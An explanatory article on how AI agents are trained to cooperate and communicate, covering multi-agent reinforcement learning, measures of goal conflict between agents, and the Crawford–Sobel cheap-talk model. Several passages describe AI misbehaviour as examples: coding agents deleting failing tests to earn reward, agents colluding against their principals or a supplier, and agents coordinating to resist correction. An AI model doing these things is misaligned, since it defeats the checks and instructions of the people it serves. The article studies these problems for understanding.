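# Training AI agents to communicate and to be aligned with one another

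## What are AI agents, and how do they learn to act together?

An AI agent is a computer program that observes its situation and takes actions over several steps to pursue an objective. For example, an agent that books a trip searches for flights, checks them against a calendar, fills in a form and pays. Agents increasingly work in groups, such as on the same software project or warehouse floor, and developers now train some of them to exchange messages and divide the work. The field that studies this training is called multi-agent reinforcement learning and draws on machine learning and game theory. Much of its vocabulary is older than the language models used in today's best-known agents.

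An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The booking program's principal is the traveller. An agent's objective comes from its developers and its training, so it may not match what the principal wants.

### Learning from reward

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action or a message based on what it has observed. In most modern agents, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine the probability of each possible action. Reward is a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 for a lost one. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and a training algorithm records the resulting rewards and adjusts the weights to make rewarded actions more likely.

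Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, counts REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, among the simplest methods of this kind. Leaving out the discount that shrinks later rewards, its rule in words is:

*change in the weights = step size × return × the direction that makes the chosen action more probable*

The return is the total reward from that moment to the end of the attempt. Suppose a robot at a junction turns left or right with equal probability, and one weight sets the log-odds of turning left. The robot turns left and earns a return of 1. With a step size of 1, one update raises the probability of turning left from 50% to about 62%. If the return had been zero, the probability would have stayed at 50%.

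Most methods make learning less noisy by subtracting a baseline from the return, usually an estimate of the agent's average return from that situation. Actions that turn out better than expected then become more likely, and the others less likely. A second network, the critic, often computes the estimate.

The rule strengthens any behavior that earned the reward, whether or not anyone intended it. If developers reward a coding agent when its program passes a set of tests, the agent can earn the same reward by deleting the failing tests as by fixing the program. Amato also points out that a policy does not take reward as an input. The training algorithm uses the reward to compare policies, and the finished agent can keep acting without rewards.

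### What changes when several agents learn at once

For example, two robots might fetch goods in the same warehouse and receive one reward for each completed order. Each robot's camera covers only its own aisle, so neither can observe the whole situation. A robot may have to remember what it passed a minute ago to act well now.

The best action for one robot also depends on what the other does. The simplest way to train the pair is to let each learn alone and treat its partner as part of the surroundings. But the partner is learning too, so the surroundings keep changing, and what a robot learned last week about the safest route may be wrong today. Amato calls this nonstationarity and notes that independent learning may never converge. Stored experience makes the problem worse when the robots draw different samples from their records, because each then updates its policy on different events.

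Agents that each learn perfectly on their own can still fail to coordinate. For example, when two robots meet head-on in a corridor, they pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, but collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Each robot may correctly learn that left and right are equally good on average and still be unable to tell which its partner will pick. They need a convention, a shared choice among equally good options, which a table of individual values does not contain.

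When agents share a reward, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed to it. This is called the credit assignment problem. For example, when an order goes out on time, both robots receive the same reward, even if one of them did nothing. COMA, a method from 2018, addresses this with a counterfactual comparison. It holds the other agents' actions fixed and calculates how much better an agent's chosen action was than its average choice. Suppose the critic estimates the team's future reward at 10 if the first robot clears the aisle and 4 if it waits, and the robot does each half the time. Its average is 7, so clearing the aisle earns a credit of 3. If the estimate is 10 whatever the second robot does, that robot's credit is zero. Amato calls COMA very influential, though newer methods tend to outperform it.

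### The standard model of a team

Researchers write such problems down as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The name is heavier than the idea. The model contains:

- a set of agents, and a set of states in which the world can be
- the actions open to each agent, and the probability that a given combination of actions moves the world from one state to another
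- the observations each agent can receive, with their probabilities
- one reward, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions together
- a limit on the number of steps, or a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

A solution is a set of policies, one per agent. The problem is decentralised because each policy maps only that agent's own history of actions and observations to its next action. It is cooperative because the agents share a single reward, and the best set of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward for the team.

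Finding that best set is very hard. In an example from Amato, four agents each have four actions and five possible observations over a history of ten steps, and the number of possible joint policies has more than 23 million digits. Practical methods are far more efficient than checking every joint policy, but Amato knows of none guaranteed to find the best one when agents see only part of the situation.

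If agents could send messages instantly, without errors and without using any resources, each could share everything it observed at every step. Amato cites a 2002 proof that a team with a shared reward can do no better than this. The team would then be, in effect, a single agent with many bodies. Real communication takes time and computation, and sharing everything is seldom practical, so agents have to learn what to send, when, and to whom.

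### Training together, acting apart

The most common way to train a team is centralised training with decentralised execution, which relaxes the restrictions during training and restores them afterwards. During training, the algorithm may use all observations, all actions and sometimes the true state of a simulated world. A critic uses this information to evaluate the team's behaviour and guide the update of each policy. After training, the developers discard the critic, and each agent acts on its own observations. Amato traces the idea to economists and engineers who, from the 1950s on, planned for a team as a whole and gave each member a part of the plan.

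The method still needs central infrastructure during training, which privacy rules or a widely scattered system may rule out, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey of traffic applications. Critics with joint information also do not reliably outperform critics with only local information. According to Amato, the two are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions, and they often perform alike in experiments because information about the other agents adds noise as well as stability to each policy's updates. Many teams also share weights, so that all agents run one network and differ only in what they have observed.

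### Shared and conflicting interests

Everything so far assumed a common payoff. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, sorts situations by how the parties' rewards relate:

| Kind of game | Rewards | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Common-payoff | All parties receive the same reward | Two people carry a sofa down a staircase |
| Mixed-motive | Interests partly agree and partly conflict | A buyer and a seller both want the sale of a used car, but at different prices |
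| Zero-sum | One side's gain is the other side's loss | Two people play cards for money |

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) observes that only a small part of a well-known classification of games is pure conflict, and that most of the games leave some room for cooperation. A count of possible games does not show how often each occurs in life, but *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) claims that pure conflict is also rare in the real world and that most interactions are mixed-motive. It also regards the common-payoff case as particularly easy, because agents that share one reward have to coordinate but have no incentive to cheat.

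The type of game a group of agents is playing depends on their rewards and whom they serve, and depends little on how similar they are. Two copies of the same program may share a reward when they repair one company's website. If they instead bargain over a price for different customers, they are in a mixed-motive game, and the Dec-POMDP no longer describes them because it assumes a single reward shared by all agents.

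### Language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece (a token) at a time, choosing each based on the text before it. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, often called a harness, connects it to the world. The harness gives the model a description of the task and the tools it can use, such as a web search or a command line. The model writes an action, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the harness stops it. In the terms used above, the text so far is the agent's history and the model is its policy. The context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, limits how much of that history the agent can use.

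Language-model agents can work in a group without having been trained together. Amato notes that in the best-known early systems, such as AutoGen and MetaGPT, developers set the pattern of interaction by hand and the agents did not learn from the team's results. Developers have since begun using reinforcement learning to train agents to work as a team.

AI agents that work together are usually arranged in a hierarchy today. An agent called the orchestrator splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, which carry them out. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of such delegation, describes this division of work. Only the orchestrator has the tools for starting other agents. Each subagent begins with its own specialised instructions, a short list of permitted tools and a separate context window, and it returns its result when done. Subagents can work at the same time, and their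 separate windows keep details, such as the contents of fifty searched documents, out of the orchestrator's limited context.

A drawback of this separation is that the orchestrator receives only what the subagents report. A group also uses far more computation. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites an estimate by Hadfield and colleagues that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. It advises developers to use a single agent until they can identify a phase of exploration that clearly benefits from parallel work.

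### How agents exchange information

In a hierarchy, agents communicate mainly by passing assignments down and results back up. The orchestrator can treat a subagent like any other tool, with a defined input and output. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently this way but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

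Agents that work as peers need a shared place to communicate. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws, each on its own virtual machine, and coordinated through a shared message board. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as many tokens. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because the separate agents were confined to core directories and roughly half of the group's finds were outside them. Within those directories, the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw.

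Agents can also communicate through their work. One agent can read a file that another has changed, and *Harness Engineering* describes a system called Hermes whose agents coordinate through a common database. Sharing files can also lead to conflicts. When Anthropic had groups of agents write a computer game in one code repository, agents running on older models often proposed conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Amato adds that any visible action can carry information, even without a message. For example, if a robot turns back from an aisle, its partner has a reason to avoid that aisle.

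Standard protocols let agents built by different organisations work together. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, gives them a common format for offering services, handing over tasks and returning results. Few coding agents use it yet. Of the eleven systems covered in *Harness Engineering*, only Google's Gemini CLI had adopted it, and the systems used simpler, private means to coordinate an orchestrator with its own subagents. Developers provide all of these channels, but in 2026 agents also used some that nobody had provided for them.

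### Why this matters now

The groups are getting larger, at least at the frontier. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) records that the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported up to 100 subagents under one orchestrator for its model Kimi K2.5 and up to 300 for its successor, K2.6. In September 2026, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* relayed Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, though the count does not separate agents in teams from agents working alone. Ordinary organisations are well behind. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026), based partly on conversations about how organisations deploy agents, found that many have several agents but few have deliberately connected them, with coding tools as the main exception. That month,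 Anthropic wrote that true multi-agent systems "are still in their infancy" and warned that exchanges between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands what makes them go well.

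## What does it mean for agents to be aligned with one another?

Researchers use "aligned" for several relations between agents. Two agents may want the same outcome, follow the same conventions, attach the same meaning to a message, or keep to the same norms. Any of these can hold without the others, so it is unclear what "aligned" means unless the writer specifies the relation.

### Four senses of mutual alignment

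Agents share goals to the extent that they prefer the same outcomes. In a common-payoff game they share them completely.

Agents that share a goal may still lack a convention, like the two robots that met head-on in a corridor. Agents can also follow the same conventions while their goals conflict, as when two drivers who obey the same traffic rules want the same parking space.

Agents share meanings when the receiver understands a message as the sender intended. Agents with the same goal can still misunderstand each other. Suppose a purchasing agent asks for delivery on 04/05, meaning 4 May, and the warehouse's agent reads it as 5 April. Both work for the same company and want the order to arrive on time, but it arrives a month early. Agents can also understand each other and still have different goals, as when a buyer and a seller agree exactly on what "final offer" means but remain far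 apart on the price.

Agents base their messages on internal representations, the patterns of numbers in which a neural network encodes what it has observed. Matching representations do not guarantee shared goals, since two copies of one network encode the same input identically even when they bargain for opposing customers. They also are not necessary for shared meanings, because two networks of different design may encode a blocked aisle quite differently and still use the words "blocked aisle" correctly with each other.

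Norms and values limit how an agent may pursue its goal. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that value alignment in a group of agents becomes an organisational problem of how they develop shared norms and ways of coordinating. It sorts values into three nested levels: universal values, those of a nation or industry, and those of a single organisation. Agents can therefore agree at one level and differ at another. For example, two hospital agents in different countries may both put patients' lives first but follow different privacy rules. The scheme leaves out the values of individual people, although an agent's principal is often an individual.

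Agents can share norms but not goals, and vice versa. The agents of two opposing lawyers can both refuse to falsify evidence while working for opposite verdicts. Two coding agents may both be trying to make a program pass its tests, but only one of them would delete the tests that fail.

### Alignment with each other and alignment with people

In AI safety, "alignment" usually refers to the relation between an AI system and people. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) contrasts this with research on multi-agent systems, where alignment means fitting individual agents' objectives to those of the group so that the agents have a reason to work together. The paper calls this objective alignment. It also divides alignment with people into human-value alignment, which is respect for fundamental human values, and preferential alignment, which is fit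 with the preferences of particular users, which may differ.

In their example, agents for a humanitarian organisation, two governments and a logistics company have to deliver medical aid together after an earthquake. All four want the aid to arrive, but the humanitarian organisation wants to distribute it by need, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents could quickly agree on a plan that delivers the aid, but to the wrong people. They would then be aligned on the shared objective but misaligned with human values.

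Carichon and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat these forms of alignment as one joint problem. They propose calling an agent aligned only if its objectives fit those of the other agents without compromising users' varied preferences and values or human well-being. This standard is demanding, and calling an agent "misaligned" would not show which part of the standard it had failed. The standard may also be impossible to meet when users' wishes are incompatible. Carichon and colleagues accept this and suggest looking for Pareto-optimal plans, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the earthquake there could be many such plans, and choosing among them would reopen the dispute over whose patients come first.

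The warning that interaction can make misalignment worse rests mainly on studies of human groups in which members defer to confident leaders or conform until they make poor decisions. These studies are a reason to test groups of agents for the same failures, but they do not show how often agents fail this way.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes alignment with a principal as "vertical" coordination, because the principal's wishes take priority over the agent's, and cooperation as "horizontal" coordination among several principals whose preferences all count. Alignment research tries to make the agent's preferences match what the principal intends, while cooperation research takes everyone's preferences as given and looks for ways they can all do better. Cooperation research therefore also studies bargaining, trust and commitment.

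When vertical alignment succeeds, the person and the agent have a purely common interest, so the agent also takes on the person's conflicts with others. If two drivers want to merge into the same gap and each hands the driving to a loyal car, the cars have the same conflict. A common interest also doesn't guarantee that the agent understands what the person means. A loyal assistant can still book the wrong flight because it misread the request.

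### Measuring shared goals

Common-payoff games and zero-sum games are the two ends of a scale of alignment. *Question about defining alignment in simple setting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks how to place the games in between and whether a payoff table contains enough information to do so. Researchers have proposed several measures, which can give conflicting results for the same pair of agents.

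#### Axelrod's conflict of interest

The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a measure in 1967 and developed it in a book in 1970. It compares what two parties might each demand with what they can obtain together. Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, writes it as a ratio of areas:

*conflict of interest = area of joint demands that cannot be met ÷ area of all joint demands*

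Suppose that two agents must agree on one of two data formats. Format *a* pays the first agent 4 and the second 3. Format *b* pays them 3 and 4. If they fail to agree, they receive 1 and 2. On a graph with one agent's payoff on each axis, the joint demands fill the rectangle between the point of failure (1, 2) and the point (4, 4), where each agent would have its favourite. Its area is 3 × 2 = 6. The demands that neither format can meet fill a square of area 1 in the top corner, so the conflict of interest is 1/6. In symbols, with *t* for the payoffs from failure:

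*c = (a₁ − b₁)(b₂ − a₂) ÷ [(a₁ − t₁)(b₂ − t₂)]*

Hausken objects that the measure gives weight to outcomes nobody could bring about. The measure rises from 1/6 to 2/3 when options are added that would give one agent 6, or the other 5, while leaving the other party no better off than failure would. Neither agent could expect the other to accept such an option.

The measure also falls when failing to agree becomes worse for the agents. If both agents receive 0 without an agreement, the rectangle grows to 16 and the conflict of interest drops to 1/16. Hausken argues that conflict should rise instead, because a worse failure makes each agent more likely to give way, which tempts the other to hold out. The dispute is partly about what "conflict" means. Axelrod measures how far interests diverge, while Hausken wants to capture how often the parties end up in open disagreement. Axelrod's ratio therefore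 describes agents' goals but doesn't reliably predict their behavior.

#### Correlation of payoffs

A simpler measure is the correlation between the agents' payoffs. Consider two firms that need the same scarce component. Each firm's agent can cooperate, by ordering only what the firm needs, or defect, by stockpiling. The payoffs are as follows, with agent A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
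|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent gets a higher payoff by stockpiling, whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other stockpiles. But if both stockpile, each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who must each decide whether to confess. In *Game-Theoretic Robustness in Cooperation and Prejudice Reduction*, Grim, Au and colleagues call the version with these four payoffs the single most studied point in game theory.

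Zizzo (2000), in *Game Harmony*, proposes correlation as a measure of how well the players' interests fit together. For each outcome, subtract an agent's average payoff from its actual payoff to get a deviation. Then:

*r = sum of (A's deviation × B's deviation) ÷ √(sum of A's squared deviations × sum of B's squared deviations)*

In this game, each agent's average payoff over the four outcomes is 2.25. When both cooperate, both deviations from that average are 0.75, and when both defect, both are −1.25. When only one agent defects, its deviation is 2.75 and the other's is −2.25. The products of the two agents' deviations add up to −10.25, and each agent's squared deviations add up to 14.75, so *r* is −10.25/14.75, or about −0.69. For comparison, *r* is +1 in a common-payoff game and −1 in a zero-sum game.

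Zizzo counts all outcomes, including those that rational players would avoid. If he counted only the outcome in which both agents defect, where each receives 1, their conflict would not show.

A correlation of −0.69 can make the game look closer to pure conflict than it is. Both agents prefer joint restraint to joint stockpiling, and the negative sign comes entirely from the two lopsided outcomes. The calculation also weights all four outcomes equally, so it depends only on the game's payoffs. If the agents both show restraint 45% of the time, both stockpile 45% of the time, and reach each lopsided outcome 5% of the time, weighting the outcomes by these frequencies gives a correlation of about +0.19. If both always stockpile, only one outcome occurs and the correlation is undefined. A correlation weighted this way depends on the agents' behavior as well as the payoffs, so it can change while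 their interests stay the same.

Correlation also doesn't measure how the agents divide the gains. In one of Zizzo's examples, one player receives exactly twice as much as the other in every outcome, and the correlation is still +1 because both want the same outcome. For more than two players, Zizzo averages the correlations of all pairs. If two agents have identical payoffs and both are completely opposed to a third, the average is −1/3, which doesn't show that two of the agents are fully aligned.

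#### Misalignment in a population

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, start from goals instead of payoffs and allow any mixture of people and AI agents. They divide life into problem areas, such as buying food, and give each agent at most one goal in each. For every pair of goals they set a conflict value between 0 (fully compatible) and 1 (mutually exclusive). Every agent also has a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it cares about the area. The score is then:

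*misalignment in one area = average over all pairs of agents of [conflict value × √(one agent's weight × the other's weight)]*

The overall score is the average across areas. With full weights, a single area's score is the probability that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals.

They apply the formula to a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For food, the customer wants convenience at a low price, the retailer wants profit, and the recommender aims for the largest possible bill at checkout. These goals hardly clash, so each pair has a conflict value of 0.1, and the score is 0.09. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, so the conflict value between customer and recommender is 0.9, and the score rises to 0.42. The overall score is 0.26. Unlike a single correlation, the formula can show that the same parties are well aligned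 in one area and badly aligned in another.

The result is only as reliable as the conflict values, which the researchers chose themselves in this example. Kierans and colleagues also note that their model describes a single moment, treats conflict as symmetric, and ignores power. It also ignores goals that support each other, so a pair of agents that help each other and a pair that have nothing to do with each other can both score 0, though correlation would distinguish them.

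Averaging over areas can also hide the most important conflict. Kierans and colleagues' study of an autonomous vehicle and a pedestrian uses eight areas, from collisions with pedestrians to keeping an appropriate speed. If one vehicle and one pedestrian conflict completely over all eight, the study's weights give a score of 0.70 for pedestrian collisions alone but only 0.21 overall, because most of the other areas matter little to either party.

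None of the three measures covers conventions or meanings. Two robots with a correlation of +1 can still collide in a corridor.

### Aligned with whom?

Agents can share goals with each other or not, and can be aligned with the people they serve or not. All four combinations are possible:

| | Aligned with their principals | Not aligned with their principals |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals shared between agents** | Two agents repair a company's website in the way the company wanted | Two coding agents that earn reward for passed tests help each other delete the failing ones |
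| **Goals in conflict between agents** | A buyer's agent and a seller's agent each bargain faithfully for their own client | Two sales agents on commission mislead customers and sabotage each other's deals |

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), a mathematical study of principals who act through agents, argues that any good measures must reflect this independence by allowing every combination of individual and collective alignment and capability. This condition on the measures does not show how common each combination is in practice. Measuring capability as well as alignment helps distinguish disloyalty from incompetence. For example, a buyer's agent that overpays may be serving the seller or may simply bargain badly.

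The same study requires that maximally capable agents, each perfectly aligned with its own principal, achieve the greatest total welfare available to the principals. Even then, every principal may get less than it would from its favourite outcome. In the component shortage, each firm's favourite outcome pays it 5, but no outcome pays 5 to both. The highest total is 6, which the firms reach when both show restraint. If their agents are loyal but cannot arrange this, the total is 2.

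### When agreement between agents betrays their principals

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) makes a serious case for making agents good at cooperating, which it expects to reduce conflict and help well-behaved AI systems rein in systems that seek power or pursue harmful goals. The ability to act together is a safeguard if most agents in a group are aligned with people, but it helps the agents resist correction if most are not.

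Shared goals are not always desirable, even among well-behaved agents. Suppose two rival manufacturers each send an agent to buy the last 1,000 memory chips from a supplier. Each manufacturer wants the chips for itself and wants to keep its budget secret. The agents could agree completely only if they wanted the same outcome, and there are only a few ways that could happen.

Both agents might serve the first manufacturer, which would betray the second. They might both adopt an aim of their own, such as closing every purchase quickly, and fail both manufacturers by paying whatever the supplier asked. Or both might try to maximise the two firms' combined profit. Each agent would then reveal its firm's budget and withdraw whenever the other firm could make more money from the chips, although neither firm hired an agent to give its competitor's profits the same weight as its own.

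Combined profit is the most tempting of these goals because both firms might gain if their agents stopped bidding against each other. But the supplier would not get a fair price, and the agents would have made an arrangement that their principals had not authorised and that the law might forbid. Whether such an arrangement counts as collusion depends on both the rules and the harm.

Both manufacturers still benefit from other kinds of alignment between their agents, such as using the same format for bids, meaning the same thing by "delivery", and keeping the contracts they sign. Only the agents' goals conflict, and removing that conflict would make each agent a worse representative of its manufacturer.

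### When loyal agents do not get on

Agents that are each aligned with their own principal will not necessarily cooperate with one another. In the component shortage, both agents are loyal, but each has a sound reason to stockpile no matter what the other does, and both firms end up worse off than if their agents had shown restraint.

Kinder principals would not necessarily solve the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the difficulty does not depend on selfishness, because members of a group who each rationally pursue their own goals, whatever those are, may all achieve less than if they had not. Two charities could each send an agent to buy vaccines for different regions. If each agent cares only about its own region, they can bid up the price until both charities can afford fewer doses. To avoid this, the agents would need a way to make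 and keep an agreement. A promise alone may not be enough, because agents with different goals may have reason to break it.

Having every agent serve the same principal removes the conflict between clients, but it does not make a team of loyal agents act like a single loyal agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. All the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, already trained to behave well individually, and every team had one shared task and no hostile members. A project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

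In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000, so no program could do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two.

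Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix it when they did. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. Another model identified the behaviors by reading the agents' records, so the percentage depends on its judgment. An experiment also suggests that diffusion of responsibility contributed, because teams using three of the five models improved substantially when the project manager put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety.

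The size of the gap depends on the task. When the agents built a news recommender that had to trade popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of only 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap on that task. Each task set two goals that no program could meet together, so a lower safety score meant that a team had balanced the goals differently, which is a less serious failing than ignoring a clear instruction. The single agents' balance served as the standard of good behavior, on the assumption that it was closer to what a well-informed decision-maker would choose. By that standard, nine agents with the same goal and the same training produced a result that one of them, working alone, would have been more likely to correct.

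## How much can agents tell each other when their goals differ?

Agents that serve different principals often have information that would help each other. But their messages are often cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff, they aren't binding, and the receiver can't verify them. The receiver therefore has to consider what the sender would gain by lying.

A receiver has reason to believe a message only to the extent that the sender benefits from the receiver knowing the truth. When two robots meet in a corridor and one signals that it will keep left, the other can believe it, because a robot that lied would crash too. In the component shortage, a promise to order only what the firm needs gives the other agent no information, since an agent that planned to stockpile could make the same promise just as easily.

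Many cases lie between these two. Suppose a department's agent knows what share of the company's computers its next job needs, and another agent, the allocator, decides what share to grant. The allocator wants to grant exactly what the job needs, while the department's agent wants slightly more, as a margin. Both would do worse if the allocator had to guess, but the allocator has to expect the department's agent to exaggerate a little.

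### The Crawford–Sobel model

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a sender in this position can credibly communicate. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), they show that the sender in effect divides the possible values into intervals and reports only which interval the true value is in. Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, derives the best-known special case. The sender observes a number *m*, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an action *a*, and each party has a quadratic loss:

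*receiver's loss = (a − m)²*

*sender's loss = (a − m − b)²*

The sender wants the action to exceed the true number by *b*, the bias. In the example, *m* is the share of the computers that the job needs, *a* is the share granted, and *b* is the margin.

The model's solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither party can do better by changing only its own. Exact honesty is not an equilibrium when *b* is above zero. If *b* is 0.1 and the allocator takes every number at face value, an agent that needs 0.5 will ask for 0.6. If the allocator learns to subtract 0.1, the agent will ask for 0.7, and so on.

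Vague messages can stop this escalation. If the only messages are "low" and "high", the agent cannot exaggerate slightly; it can only make a large jump, which may get it far more than it wants. Jiang shows that any two actions the receiver takes in equilibrium must be at least *b* apart, which limits their number. Each message therefore covers an interval of numbers, and the receiver's best response is the interval's midpoint.

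The cuts between intervals have to be in the right places. At a cut, the sender must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, or senders just to one side of it would switch. Its preferred action there, the cut plus *b*, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints. If *x*₀, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are three successive boundaries, then:

*x₁ + b = ½ × [(x₀ + x₁)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2]*

Rearranging gives *x₂ − x₁ = (x₁ − x₀) + 4b*, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* intervals, these extra lengths add up to 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must be less than 1 to leave room for the first interval. The largest possible number of intervals is:

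*N = the smallest integer not below −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)*

| Bias *b* | Largest number of intervals | Cuts | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, "low" covers numbers up to 0.3 and "high" covers the rest. The allocator grants 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An agent that needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both grants, so it is indifferent between the two messages. An agent that needs 0.2 wants 0.3 and does better by truthfully sending "low", while an agent that needs 0.35 wants 0.45 and does better by sending "high". A third interval is impossible because each interval must be 0.4 longer than the one before it, and the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2, which is more than the full range of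 1.

The "low" interval is narrower because the sender is biased upward. An agent that wants more has little reason to understate its need, so the allocator can infer that need more precisely from "low" than from "high".

At a bias of 0.25 or more, messages carry no information, and the allocator can do no better than always grant 0.5. This outcome, called babbling, is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias, because the agent has no reason to send informative messages if the allocator ignores them, and the allocator has no reason to use messages that are uninformative. The formula therefore gives a maximum and does not predict how much agents will communicate. However, Crawford and Sobel show that, under certain assumptions, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals when they compare equilibria before the agent learns its number. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected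 mistakes in the proof that interval equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

### Experiments with learning agents

Most early experiments on emergent communication did not test agents with differing goals. In the representative studies that Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) describe in their survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, the agents share one reward.

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) compared shared and separate rewards. Two neural-network agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew how much it valued each item, but not how much the other did. They took turns up to a randomly chosen limit of four to ten rounds, and received nothing if they failed to agree. Selfish agents each earned the value of their own share, while "prosocial" agents each earned the combined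 value of both shares, which made their negotiation a common-payoff game.

The agents could have either or both of two channels. One showed the other party the proposed division, which became binding if accepted. The other carried strings of symbols with no initial meaning, so it was cheap talk. The researchers scored each pair by its share of the greatest possible combined reward:

| | No channel | Cheap talk only | Both channels |
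|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial agents | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Cheap talk did not help the selfish agents, whose messages were mostly one symbol repeated. Cao and colleagues trained a separate classifier to infer the agents' hidden values from the messages. It was right about the agent that moved second 81% of the time when the agents were prosocial and 25% when they were selfish, compared with 20% for a baseline without the messages. The prosocial agents gained little from talking because they already scored 0.95 without it.

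Crawford and Sobel's theory allows some communication when interests diverge, with two informative messages possible at a bias of 0.1 and seven at 0.01. Cao and colleagues read it as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount, and consider the selfish agents' silence in line with that prediction. This reading overstates the theory, as does *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), which describes babbling as the only equilibrium when incentives diverge. The silence could mean that no useful code was stable in Cao and colleagues' game, or that training failed to find one.

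*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) varied how much two agents' goals conflicted. A sender and a receiver each had a target on a circle. The sender sent a message, the receiver chose a point, and each lost in proportion to that point's distance from its own target. The angle between the targets ranged from 0°, where the targets were the same, to 180°, where one agent's gain was the other's loss. Without communication, the chosen point would be 90° from each target on average.

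Communication emerged in partly competitive games and declined as the angle between the agents' targets grew, as the theory broadly predicts. From 120° on, the agents transferred almost no information. They still had something to gain at 120°, because a point halfway between the targets would have left each of them only 60° off.

The 1982 numbers do not apply to this game. On a line, each interval must be longer than the one before it, which is impossible around a circle because the last interval borders the first. By the same reasoning as before, no informative code is an equilibrium on the circle at any angle above zero. The agents that communicated at moderate angles therefore shared more information than they could at an equilibrium, perhaps because training adjusts agents gradually and need not bring them to one.

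Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication, which benefits both parties, from manipulation, in which the sender gains at the receiver's expense. They could not reproduce the negotiation results of Cao and colleagues, and they suggest that agents in that game develop a code only if both benefit from it. After slightly changing the game, they did get competing agents to communicate, so self-interest alone does not prevent agents from learning a code.

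Higher rewards or informative messages are not enough to show that agents are communicating. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents on simple payoff tables and found that some sent messages that predicted the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. They recommend also measuring whether a message changes what the receiver does.

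### What changes the limit

The Crawford–Sobel limit applies to a single exchange in which lying carries no penalty and nobody can check the message. Changing any of these conditions can make honesty the better choice for the sender.

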